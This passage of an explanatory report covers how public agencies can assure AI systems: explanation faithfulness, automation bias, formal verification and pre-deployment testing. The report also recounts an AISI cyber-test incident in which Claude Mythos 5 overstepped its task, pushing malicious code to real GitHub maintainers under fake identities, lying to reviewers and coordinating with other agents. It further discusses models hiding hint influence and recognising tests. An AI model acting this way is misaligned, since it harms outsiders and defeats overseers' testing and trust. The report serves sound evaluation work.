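In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models decide on job, loan and university applications. Software produced pairs of applications that were meant to differ in only one respect. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for members of minority religions, but it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. In one example, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious problem in one version and as acceptable in the other.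 Google's Gemma 3 27B approved applications 4.4 percentage points more often when their tone was formal, and it mostly didn't mention the tone either. In the agency's case, a difference of that size would affect 44 of every 1,000 people who write informally.

Some pairs may have differed in other ways, although a quality check removed 42 per cent of the attributes that the software proposed. About a third of the reported effects have margins of error that include zero. But the method found 85 per cent of the biases that the researchers had secretly planted in a model, and an agency could use it with only black-box access.

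Other experiments give the model a misleading hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions, adding hints such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7 per cent of them, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. When the hint was a claim that the model had chosen the suggested answer before, the rate was only 35.5 per cent.

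These figures depend on the judging method. A second automatic method put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent. Young's rate for the model DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, whereas an earlier study with less explicit hints reported 39 per cent.

The location of the acknowledgement matters more to a claimant. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' written reasoning, but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so the gap does not prove that the models were hiding anything. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the two texts diverged in 55.4 per cent of 10,506 similar cases. An agency that sends claimants only the final answer should at least keep the written reasoning on file. (Its use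 for monitoring a model is a separate subject.)

The best evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They object that tests based on hints become less useful as models learn to ignore the hints. (Recent Claude models follow wrong hints less often than older ones, but they have not stopped.) Their own test asks whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Five other language models predicted the answers of 18 models in 7,000 such cases, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is

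(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, if an explanation raised accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, it would remove 9 of the 30 points of error, and the measure would be 30 per cent. The actual results ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so the explanations were informative.

However, explanations from a different model that had given the same answer were almost as useful. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations scored 35.9 per cent and those from other models scored 31.7 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore came from a plausible argument for the answer, and only a small part came from information the model had about itself.

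In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on and kill four men and making it swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it made the car swerve and kill the men. If the agency sent 10,000 explanations with the same failure rate, between 500 and 1,500 would seriously mislead a reader about how the model treats similar claims.

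An official can test some reasons directly. If the model's stated reason for marking a letter "review" is that it does not mention a landlord, the official can add a sentence about the landlord and run the letter again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran this kind of test on small open-weight models whose stated reason for rejecting an option was that its description lacked some fact. For three models, adding the fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. A second group of models showed no significant effect. In an early trial, about a third of the specific complaints were false, because the description already contained the fact.

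Training may make models' explanations more faithful. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded two small models for mentioning an inserted phrase if, and only if, it had changed their decision. The correlation between a phrase's influence on the decision and the model's mention of it rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, where 1 would be perfect. But models trained on one kind of insertion, such as random words, mentioned other kinds, such as a user's opinion, little or no more often than before. An agency therefore cannot assume that a model trained to mention the influences its developers anticipated will also mention others.

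A single explanation may also be unrepresentative, because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, the same model can give different answers and reasons when it receives the same input twice. Mayne and colleagues measured this variation in two models and found that it accounted for less than half of the shortfall. The agency should run the letter through the model several times before using the model's stated reason to defend a disputed decision.

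### Whether explanations help the reviewer

Even a true explanation is of little use to the claimant if the official who reads it approves whatever the model suggests. The US military's research agency, DARPA, ran a large programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Some of its teams used information from inside neural networks to explain their decisions, though Sheh and Monteath noted that nothing guaranteed that the explanation came from the same operations as the decision. The programme's managers later reported that users preferred systems with explanations. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse.

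In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Providing explanations made no significant difference. But where people alone were better than the AI alone, working together improved the result. This is encouraging for the housing agency if its reviewers can phone claimants and examine bank statements that the model never receives, but less so if they see only the model's inputs and its score.

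After examining 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight, Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, argued in 2022 that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. In his view, the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms and make front-line staff responsible for the errors. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that its use is justified and that the proposed oversight works.

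*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) collects evidence on how people respond to algorithmic advice. In one experiment, a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes increased the racial disparity in them. Dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. But judges in Kentucky who received a risk tool adjusted to its recommendations at first and then gradually returned to their old habits, so reviewers can also fail by ignoring good advice.

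Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, comes partly from how the work is arranged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. If the agency's reviewers can confirm a flag with one click but must write a paragraph to clear it, the agency is encouraging them to confirm it.

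Such experiments may exaggerate the problem for professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. All four studies without such evidence used experts doing work that matched their jobs. A few studies with experts like these did find bias, but their evidence was much weaker. The content of an explanation may also matter. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a benefit from explanations about fairness in an experiment on parole decisions.

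The agency can test its own staff without settling this debate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gives a suitable design. Cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public identified aircraft as friendly or hostile before and after they received advice, some of which was deliberately wrong. The agency could give reviewers 100 sound claims without flags and 100 similar ones with flags and explanations. If they cleared 90 of the first group and only 60 of the second, the flags would have caused about 30 mistakes. The agency could then test whether a different explanation or form reduced that number.

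### Checking the letter against the law

Another response is to check whether an explanation justifies the decision in law, rather than whether it matches the model's computation. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a system that does this for CalFresh, California's food benefit. A language model translates the regulations and the agency's explanation into logical rules. A separate program, called a solver, then checks whether the rules, the facts of the case and the decision can all be true together. If they cannot, it lists the provisions involved.

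In one case, a county stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. The explanation passed because his monthly income was $2,678.41 and the limit was $2,082. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the same explanation, the explanation failed, and the solver identified the income provision.

They tested 50 real cases in this way and reported an accuracy of 97.7 per cent. The test was easy, though, because they made every faulty case by reversing the decision. This produced errors that few officials would make, such as granting a benefit because the income was too high. The system was also less precise at identifying the relevant provisions, scoring 0.83 out of 1 for citizenship cases but only 0.51 for income cases, which would matter most to a housing agency.

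Still, the approach suits public administration because it works whether a learned model, a written rule or an official made the decision. But the check relies on the recorded facts and does not show what caused the decision. If Robodebt's averaged incomes had been recorded as people's real fortnightly earnings, its debt letters could have passed the check.

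## Can a learned model be proved to meet a specification?

The solver that checked California's benefit letters examined one decision at a time, after an official had made it. A proof about the model would cover every decision in a stated range before the model made any of them. Aircraft software makers must already give strong assurances in advance, so aviation is a good example of what changes when part of the software is a learned model.

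### How aviation certifies software

Authorities in Europe and the United States accept the standard DO-178C for software on aircraft. A manufacturer writes down what the software must do and links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. An inspector can follow these links in either direction. The manufacturer must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement. Engineers also measure how much of the code the tests run, because an untested part might do something nobody asked for. The standard is strictest at level A, for software whose failure could cause a crash, and much less strict at level D, where a failure would be a minor problem.

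The housing agency's 10 per cent rule would be easy to certify in this way. The requirement corresponds to one comparison in the code, and tests with gaps of 9.9, 10 and 10.1 per cent would check it. In the learned model, nobody can say which requirement the weight of −2 serves. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three aviation industry specialists, add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that measuring test coverage is pointless too. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

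Formal verification treats the whole network as one large formula and checks whether any permitted input would make that formula break the requirement. It therefore does not need to link the requirement to any particular weight.

### A proof by hand

Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two neurons and one output, *y*:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

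*y* = *h*₂ − *h*₁

The specification is that *y* must never be negative. Testing cannot settle this, because there are infinitely many inputs.

The method that needs the least computation tracks only the smallest and largest value each quantity can have. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 1. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does *h*₂. The output is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct, but they do not prove the specification. For *y* to reach −1, *h*₁ would have to be 1, which requires *x*₁ = 1, and *h*₂ would have to be 0, which requires *x*₁ = 0. The method does not detect this conflict because it calculates each neuron's bounds separately.

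Splitting the problem into cases gives an exact answer. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ is never negative, so *h*₂ always equals it. That leaves two cases for *h*₁:

- If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, then *h*₁ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which is never negative.
- If *x*₁ is less than *x*₂, then *h*₁ = 0, and *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is never negative either.

This proves the specification for every input, but each neuron that could be on or off can double the number of cases. Ten such neurons give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as the main limit on exact methods. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method always avoids such growth.

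Modern tools therefore try to avoid splitting. One technique replaces a neuron's output with a straight line that is never below it. In the example, *h*₁ is never more than ½(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ½. Substituting this line into the formula for *y* shows that the output is at least ½*x*₁ + 1½*x*₂ − ½, which cannot be less than −½. This bound is closer to the true minimum than −1 and takes almost no computation, but a tool would still have to split *h*₁ to finish the proof. If it ran out of time first, it would return "unknown", even though the specification is true.

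### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known test of these methods is ACAS Xu, an experimental system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. It receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five options: a strong or weak turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn. The system chooses the option with the lowest score.

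The developers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but it could still give bad advice on inputs between the tested points. Katz and colleagues looked for proofs instead, using the program they describe in *Reluplex* (2017). It searches for an input that breaks the specification, repairs inconsistent neuron values as it goes, and splits a neuron into cases only after five repairs have failed. It often needed to split only about 10 per cent of the neurons. The table gives some results.

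| Specification | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | All proved | 11 hours |
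| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time | Not reported |

The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so if they had just advised a turn, they might rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the other aircraft was far away. The experts who wrote the specification had not allowed for this, so they had written a requirement they did not want to enforce, even though the system had only five inputs and a single purpose.

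Nine years later, these proofs are routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds for many of the proofs, whereas Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours per network for the first specification in the table.

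### Larger networks and smaller claims

The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winner proved all 18 specifications for it. But these proofs cover much less than the ACAS Xu proofs, because each one shows only that small changes to some or all of the pixels in one photograph cannot alter its label.

A proof may cover only a tiny range of changes to the input. In one set of 100 checks on networks that recognise objects for indoor robots, the best tools proved 93. In these checks, the camera could move by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, or turn by angles such as a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. If the housing agency had such proofs for a model that looks for damp in photographs, they would not cover a photograph taken one step to the left.

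Models tend to be less accurate when they are trained so that more can be proved about them. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. One classified 84 per cent of test images correctly. For 66 per cent, its answer was correct and provably stayed correct when every colour value changed by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. When the proofs had to cover changes of up to 8, a network of the same design classified only 57 per cent of images correctly, and its answer provably stayed correct for 35 per cent.

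Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The benchmark's designers deliberately kept the competition's image transformers small, with fewer than 80,000 weights, but the winner still proved only 123 of 200 specifications for them. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200. That result is hard to interpret because ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, and this benchmark could expose few wrong proofs, since its designers had removed most of the false specifications.

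An agency that receives such a proof therefore has to consider whether the tool itself works. The tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, whereas the winner gave one. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, although computers round their results, which can matter when a score is very close to a limit. The organisers want tools eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as proof checkers already do for conventional code. (AI is making the tools easier to build. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was the work of two people who had Anthropic's Claude Code write it over two months, and it gave no wrong answers in the main part of the competition.)

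### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation authorities do not yet allow learned models in the most critical systems, even with formal proofs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept them only below levels A and B, the two highest. The models must also learn from labelled examples before they enter service. Collision avoidance normally ranks above level C, so a network like those of ACAS Xu would probably not qualify, even with its proofs.

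EASA's rules are still proposals. In November 2025 it published draft specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which respond to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 it opened a third version of its technical guidance for ten weeks of comments. The new version also covers models that learn by trial and error, and systems that operate with little human involvement. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) concedes that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data. It wants evidence about the training data and the model's performance and robustness, as well as monitoring once the system is in use. Formal analysis of networks is one of several methods it is exploring.

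The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also accepts, on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, that traditional design assurance is not enough, and it decides case by case. Collins Aerospace, for example, agreed with the FAA on the evidence needed for a small network that suggests cruising altitudes. The system is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which continue to change, and it will start with learned systems.

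A joint standard for learned models, ED-324, was due in mid-2026. EUROCAE, the European body helping to write it, still lists it as a draft on its *WG-114* page, with a target date of 31 December. The first version will cover only levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the standard's emphasis on how developers build a model, because the FAA wants evidence about the finished model. That concern seems justified for public agencies too, since a supplier could follow every step of a good process and still deliver a model that has learned an unwanted rule.

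### The specification problem

Officials could easily write useful specifications for the housing agency's nine-number model, such as a requirement that a larger income gap never turns a flag into a pass. A flagged claim has a score above zero, so *a* must be more than 0.5. Each further percentage point of income gap then adds 0.5 to *a* and takes at most 0.2 off the score through *b*. The score therefore rises by at least 0.3 and the claim stays flagged, which proves the requirement for every claim.

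They might also require that one more employer never turns a flag into a pass. The model violates this requirement, and a verification tool would produce a counterexample, such as a claimant with a gap of 8 per cent who goes from three employers to four. The agency would have discovered the odd treatment of people with three employers without suspecting it, but somebody would still have had to write the requirement. The same kind of check can find failures in better-studied models. In the 2026 competition, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 monotonicity specifications for the ACAS Xu networks.

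The language model that reads claimants' letters is a harder case. Suppose the agency wants it to flag for review every letter that mentions an eviction. A formal specification would have to define which sequences of words mention an eviction, including misspellings and indirect mentions such as "my landlord has changed the locks". A program that could decide this correctly for every letter would already do the job the agency wanted the model to do.

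The agency could use a second learned model as the definition, but if that model misjudged 2 per cent of letters, a model proved always to agree with it would misjudge the same letters. Requirements such as "be truthful" or "do no harm" are harder still, because whether an answer meets them also depends on facts outside the conversation. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a report on US military software, notes that software can satisfy a requirement written in ordinary language and still not do what people expected.

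Some useful requirements avoid the problem of meaning. The agency could demand that changing only the claimant's name never changes the result. It could prove this for one letter and a list of 1,000 names by running all 1,000 versions. It could not do this for every possible letter, because if the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible letters of 200 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that proofs about language models are feasible only if somebody can describe the permitted inputs with a compact rule, such as a fixed template, so that a tool does not have to consider them one by one.

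In one competition benchmark, researchers work around this for text. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 weights then classifies them, for instance to detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Researchers rewrote each sentence in several ways and drew a box around the resulting numbers. Verification tools then checked whether the small network classified every point in the box correctly. They proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. The proofs do not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new phrasing of the question might fall outside the box.

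### Proofs built on interpretability

If researchers know how a model performs a task, they may be able to write a much shorter proof of how accurately it does so. Gross and colleagues tested this in 2024 on small transformers that pick the largest number from a list. They wrote 102 proof strategies for establishing a lower limit on the models' accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more accurate account of the mechanism gave a limit closer to the true accuracy. The main obstacle was that many small, unexplained deviations added up.

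*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related idea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. Interpretability researchers often find that part of a model attends to a certain word in one text, but they do not know whether this would still hold if the input changed slightly. The method encloses all the slightly changed inputs in a geometric shape and calculates limits on the attention for the whole shape at once. The team checked 480 cases in the first layer, drawn from five samples of text, taking about one second per sample. They then extended the method to the second of GPT-2's 12 layers.

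These proofs could make interpretability findings more reliable, which would help an agency that had based a decision on such a finding. But they show only where the model's early layers attend, and not what the model will decide, which a claimant needs to know.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed a more ambitious use of proof, called Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which anyone can check, that the system meets the specification or that the probability of harm is below a given limit.

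The proof can cover what the network proposes instead of the network's weights. An AI system could propose an action or a plan, and a separate program would allow it only if there was a proof that it was safe according to the world model. Otherwise the program would use a simpler method that people already trusted. This avoids the difficulty of verifying a huge network.

Critics reply that the hard part then becomes building the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs are about symbols and that nobody can model the world well enough for a proof to rule out the most serious dangers, such as those involving biology. Even the ACAS Xu proofs assume that the sensors report the other aircraft's position correctly.

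Suppose an AI system schedules the housing agency's rent payments, and a proof limits the yearly chance of a mass payment failure to 1 in 100,000, provided the world model is right. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the world model is wrong in some important way, the proof by itself supports an overall limit of only about 1 in 100. Making the proven limit a thousand times lower would barely change that figure.

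Supporters answer that engineers have always relied on imperfect models. They can require an action to be safe under several rival world models, choose cautious assumptions, and return control to the simpler method when events no longer match the model. They also want to start with limited tasks, such as running a power grid, where the science is good. This answer is reasonable for such tasks but much weaker for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, because nobody has a reliable model of how its words affect them.

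AI systems now write many proofs, which weakens another objection, that writing specifications and proofs takes too long for anyone to use the approach. People still have to decide what the specification should require, and the 35 acceptable failures of ACAS Xu suggest that they will need several attempts.

The UK has the largest public test of these ideas, a programme called Safeguarded AI at its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple led it at first, and Nora Ammann, who helped to write the 2024 proposal, now does. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan was to show that the most advanced AI could be useful in business and in safety-critical work. ARIA had intended to fund a dedicated team to develop the machine learning for this, but it cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explained that it expected ordinary AI progress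 to supply many of the abilities soon. It moved its efforts to the mathematical tools for writing and checking specifications.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* update then announced a further shift towards applications, probably beginning with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware in real use are correct. Examples include containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. These targets are easier to specify than how a language model should behave, and success would still help agencies that use language models.

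The housing agency, for instance, could ask for proof that its payment software never stops a benefit without a reviewer's recorded decision. The proof would cover only the conventional code around the model, so it would remain valid after the agency retrained or replaced the model, whereas a proof about the model's weights would have to be redone.

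## What can testing before approval show?

The housing agency's staff can usually tell when the model has misread an eviction letter, even though nobody can write a formal specification for reading one correctly. The agency can therefore collect letters, have staff decide the right answers, run the model and count its mistakes. This test requires only black-box access but, unlike a proof, it covers only the letters collected. The agency must use statistics to draw conclusions about other letters, and the assumptions this requires often don't hold for AI systems.

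### The arithmetic of a clean record

Say the model reads 3,000 test letters without a mistake. If it misreads a share *p* of all letters, its chance of getting *n* letters right in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. It is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 letters, the bound is one in 1,000.

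A model that misreads one letter in 1,000 would still pass this test about one time in 20. If the agency receives 200,000 letters a year, a model with a clean record could still misread 200 of them. To support a claim that the error rate is below one in a million, the agency would need to test 3 million letters without an error. Establishing the right answers for those letters would take one person about 30 years at one minute per letter.

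A single mistake in the 3,000 letters raises the bound to about one in 630. If the supplier then corrects the model, the agency needs to test it on new letters. A clean result on the same letters would be weak evidence, because the supplier made the correction with one of them in mind.

The formula assumes that the test letters are a random sample of those the model will receive, and that one result does not affect another. It also assumes that staff notice every mistake and that the model behaves in use as it did in the test. If staff notice only six in ten mistakes, finding none in 3,000 letters supports a mistake rate below one in 600, not one in 1,000.

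The first assumption fails when the caseload changes. If only 30 of the 3,000 letters came from people in temporary accommodation, the bound for that group is about 10 per cent. If a flood then raised the group's share of the caseload from 1 to 20 per cent, misreadings in this group alone could reach 2 per cent of all letters, twenty times the original bound.

An adversary chooses the wording of a letter deliberately. If one phrasing in a billion makes the model approve any claim, 3 million random tests have a 0.3 per cent chance of including it, but a fraudster who knows the phrasing can use it every time. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, showed that attackers can automate the search for such phrasings. It published a technique that generates inputs that get past the best-defended systems on many different requests.

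Agents, which are models that work through long tasks with tools such as a web browser, are even harder to test this way. Each action changes what the agent meets next, so a run of several hundred actions counts as only one trial. The agent may also reach a situation that no tester imagined, as happened to AISI in July 2026.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI was measuring how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated computer network. The staff had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. They ran seven models 122 times in total. On 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

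The staff stopped every run within an hour and read the records. In 10 runs, an agent had acted against real people or organisations that had no part in the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 that Mythos 5 made, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

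In the worst run, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route to the data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Mythos 5 tried the permitted routes and failed. It then found that a machine in the test contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and planned to plant malicious code in a project there so that the machine would download it. The project belonged to developers who had no connection to the test.

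Mythos 5 opened an account, submitted the code as a proposed change and emailed the maintainers, posing as a human user. An outside developer ran some of the code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. Mythos 5 then created a second identity to vouch for the change. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer pointed out problems, Mythos 5 called them an "honest mistake" and pretended to have fixed them while trying to add the malicious code again. The maintainers refused the change, but the run ended only because the agent had used up its allowance of text.

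AISI found no resulting harm but thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. It accepted part of the blame. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet this way, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. The faulty instructions made the task harder but don't fully explain what happened, since some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve it as intended.

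Even if the runs had been independent, a team that stopped after ten runs of Mythos 5 would have had about a one in ten chance of seeing nothing wrong. They were not independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had so far scanned about 40,000 transcripts from earlier tests for similar behaviour that might have gone unnoticed.

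### Replaying the attack

Both organisations then replayed the run without real internet access, changing the record the model was working from. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from early points, but in only 13 per cent after researchers edited its earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when the edited record showed that the developers were real. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic suspects a kind of "momentum" kept the model going.

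AISI's researchers started later in the run. When an agent's record grows too long, software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, including one that said the maintainer was a real person. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25.

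Different starting points probably explain the apparent conflict between these results and Anthropic's fall from 83 to 13 per cent. Anthropic's early replays began before the model had settled on the attack, whereas AISI's began when the plan was complete and the model was about to carry it out.

AISI also found that after about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, yet it kept attacking at the same rate as before. So if the housing agency interviewed a model before approving it and asked whether it would ever contact a claimant's employer without permission, a correct answer would be poor evidence of what the model would do halfway through a difficult task.

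When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. In 90 per cent of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12 per cent it treated the 2026 date as a sign that the environment was fake. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but they don't have the training data to check.

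Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen a model manipulate real people in this way. It also said the safeguards on its public models would have flagged the behaviour immediately. In the replays, three newer models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal Anthropic model) began the attack between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. Anthropic and AISI agree on most of the facts but disagree about why the newer models did better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, whereas AISI cannot rule out that the models were careful because they recognised a test.

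### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines the assumption that the model will behave the same way in use. Researchers measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or by asking the model afterwards what the task was for. The two methods can give very different results. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it would stay within its limits) in 2 per cent of runs, but identified the task as one in 45 per cent of its answers when asked. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers. But evidence from Anthropic's interpretability tools suggests that a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

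These figures come from a larger experiment in which AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for stopping short | Stated that its tools' results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
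| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |

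Opus 5.5 made no attempts in 300 runs, which by the 3/*n* rule supports a rate below 1 per cent. But those runs repeated 100 scenarios three times each, so for a new scenario the evidence is closer to 100 trials and a bound of 3 per cent. Even that bound holds only if the model would act the same way outside a test, and the newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. GPT-5.5 also had a clean record, but it mostly stopped because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where an attack was easier.

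Simulation awareness, shown in the last column of the table, can mislead in the opposite direction. A model that correctly recognises a simulation may do things there that it would not do to real people, so the test can overstate the danger. This makes GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent hard to interpret. However, models also sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. In the system card (the developer's published account of the model's tests) for GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI reported simulation awareness in 0.76 per cent of its internal deployment traffic, which is real work. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

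That advice seems right. In separate incidents at Anthropic, testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model that attacks whatever it believes is simulated will attack real systems when it mistakes them for simulated ones.

Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret. If the letter-reading model recognises nine in ten of the agency's 3,000 test letters as tests and takes special care with them, only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and the bound rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. If it recognises them all, the clean record is no evidence about ordinary use. AISI tested whether two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage safety research, and neither did so spontaneously. AISI did not conclude that they never would, because it had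 tried a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models had recognised them as tests.

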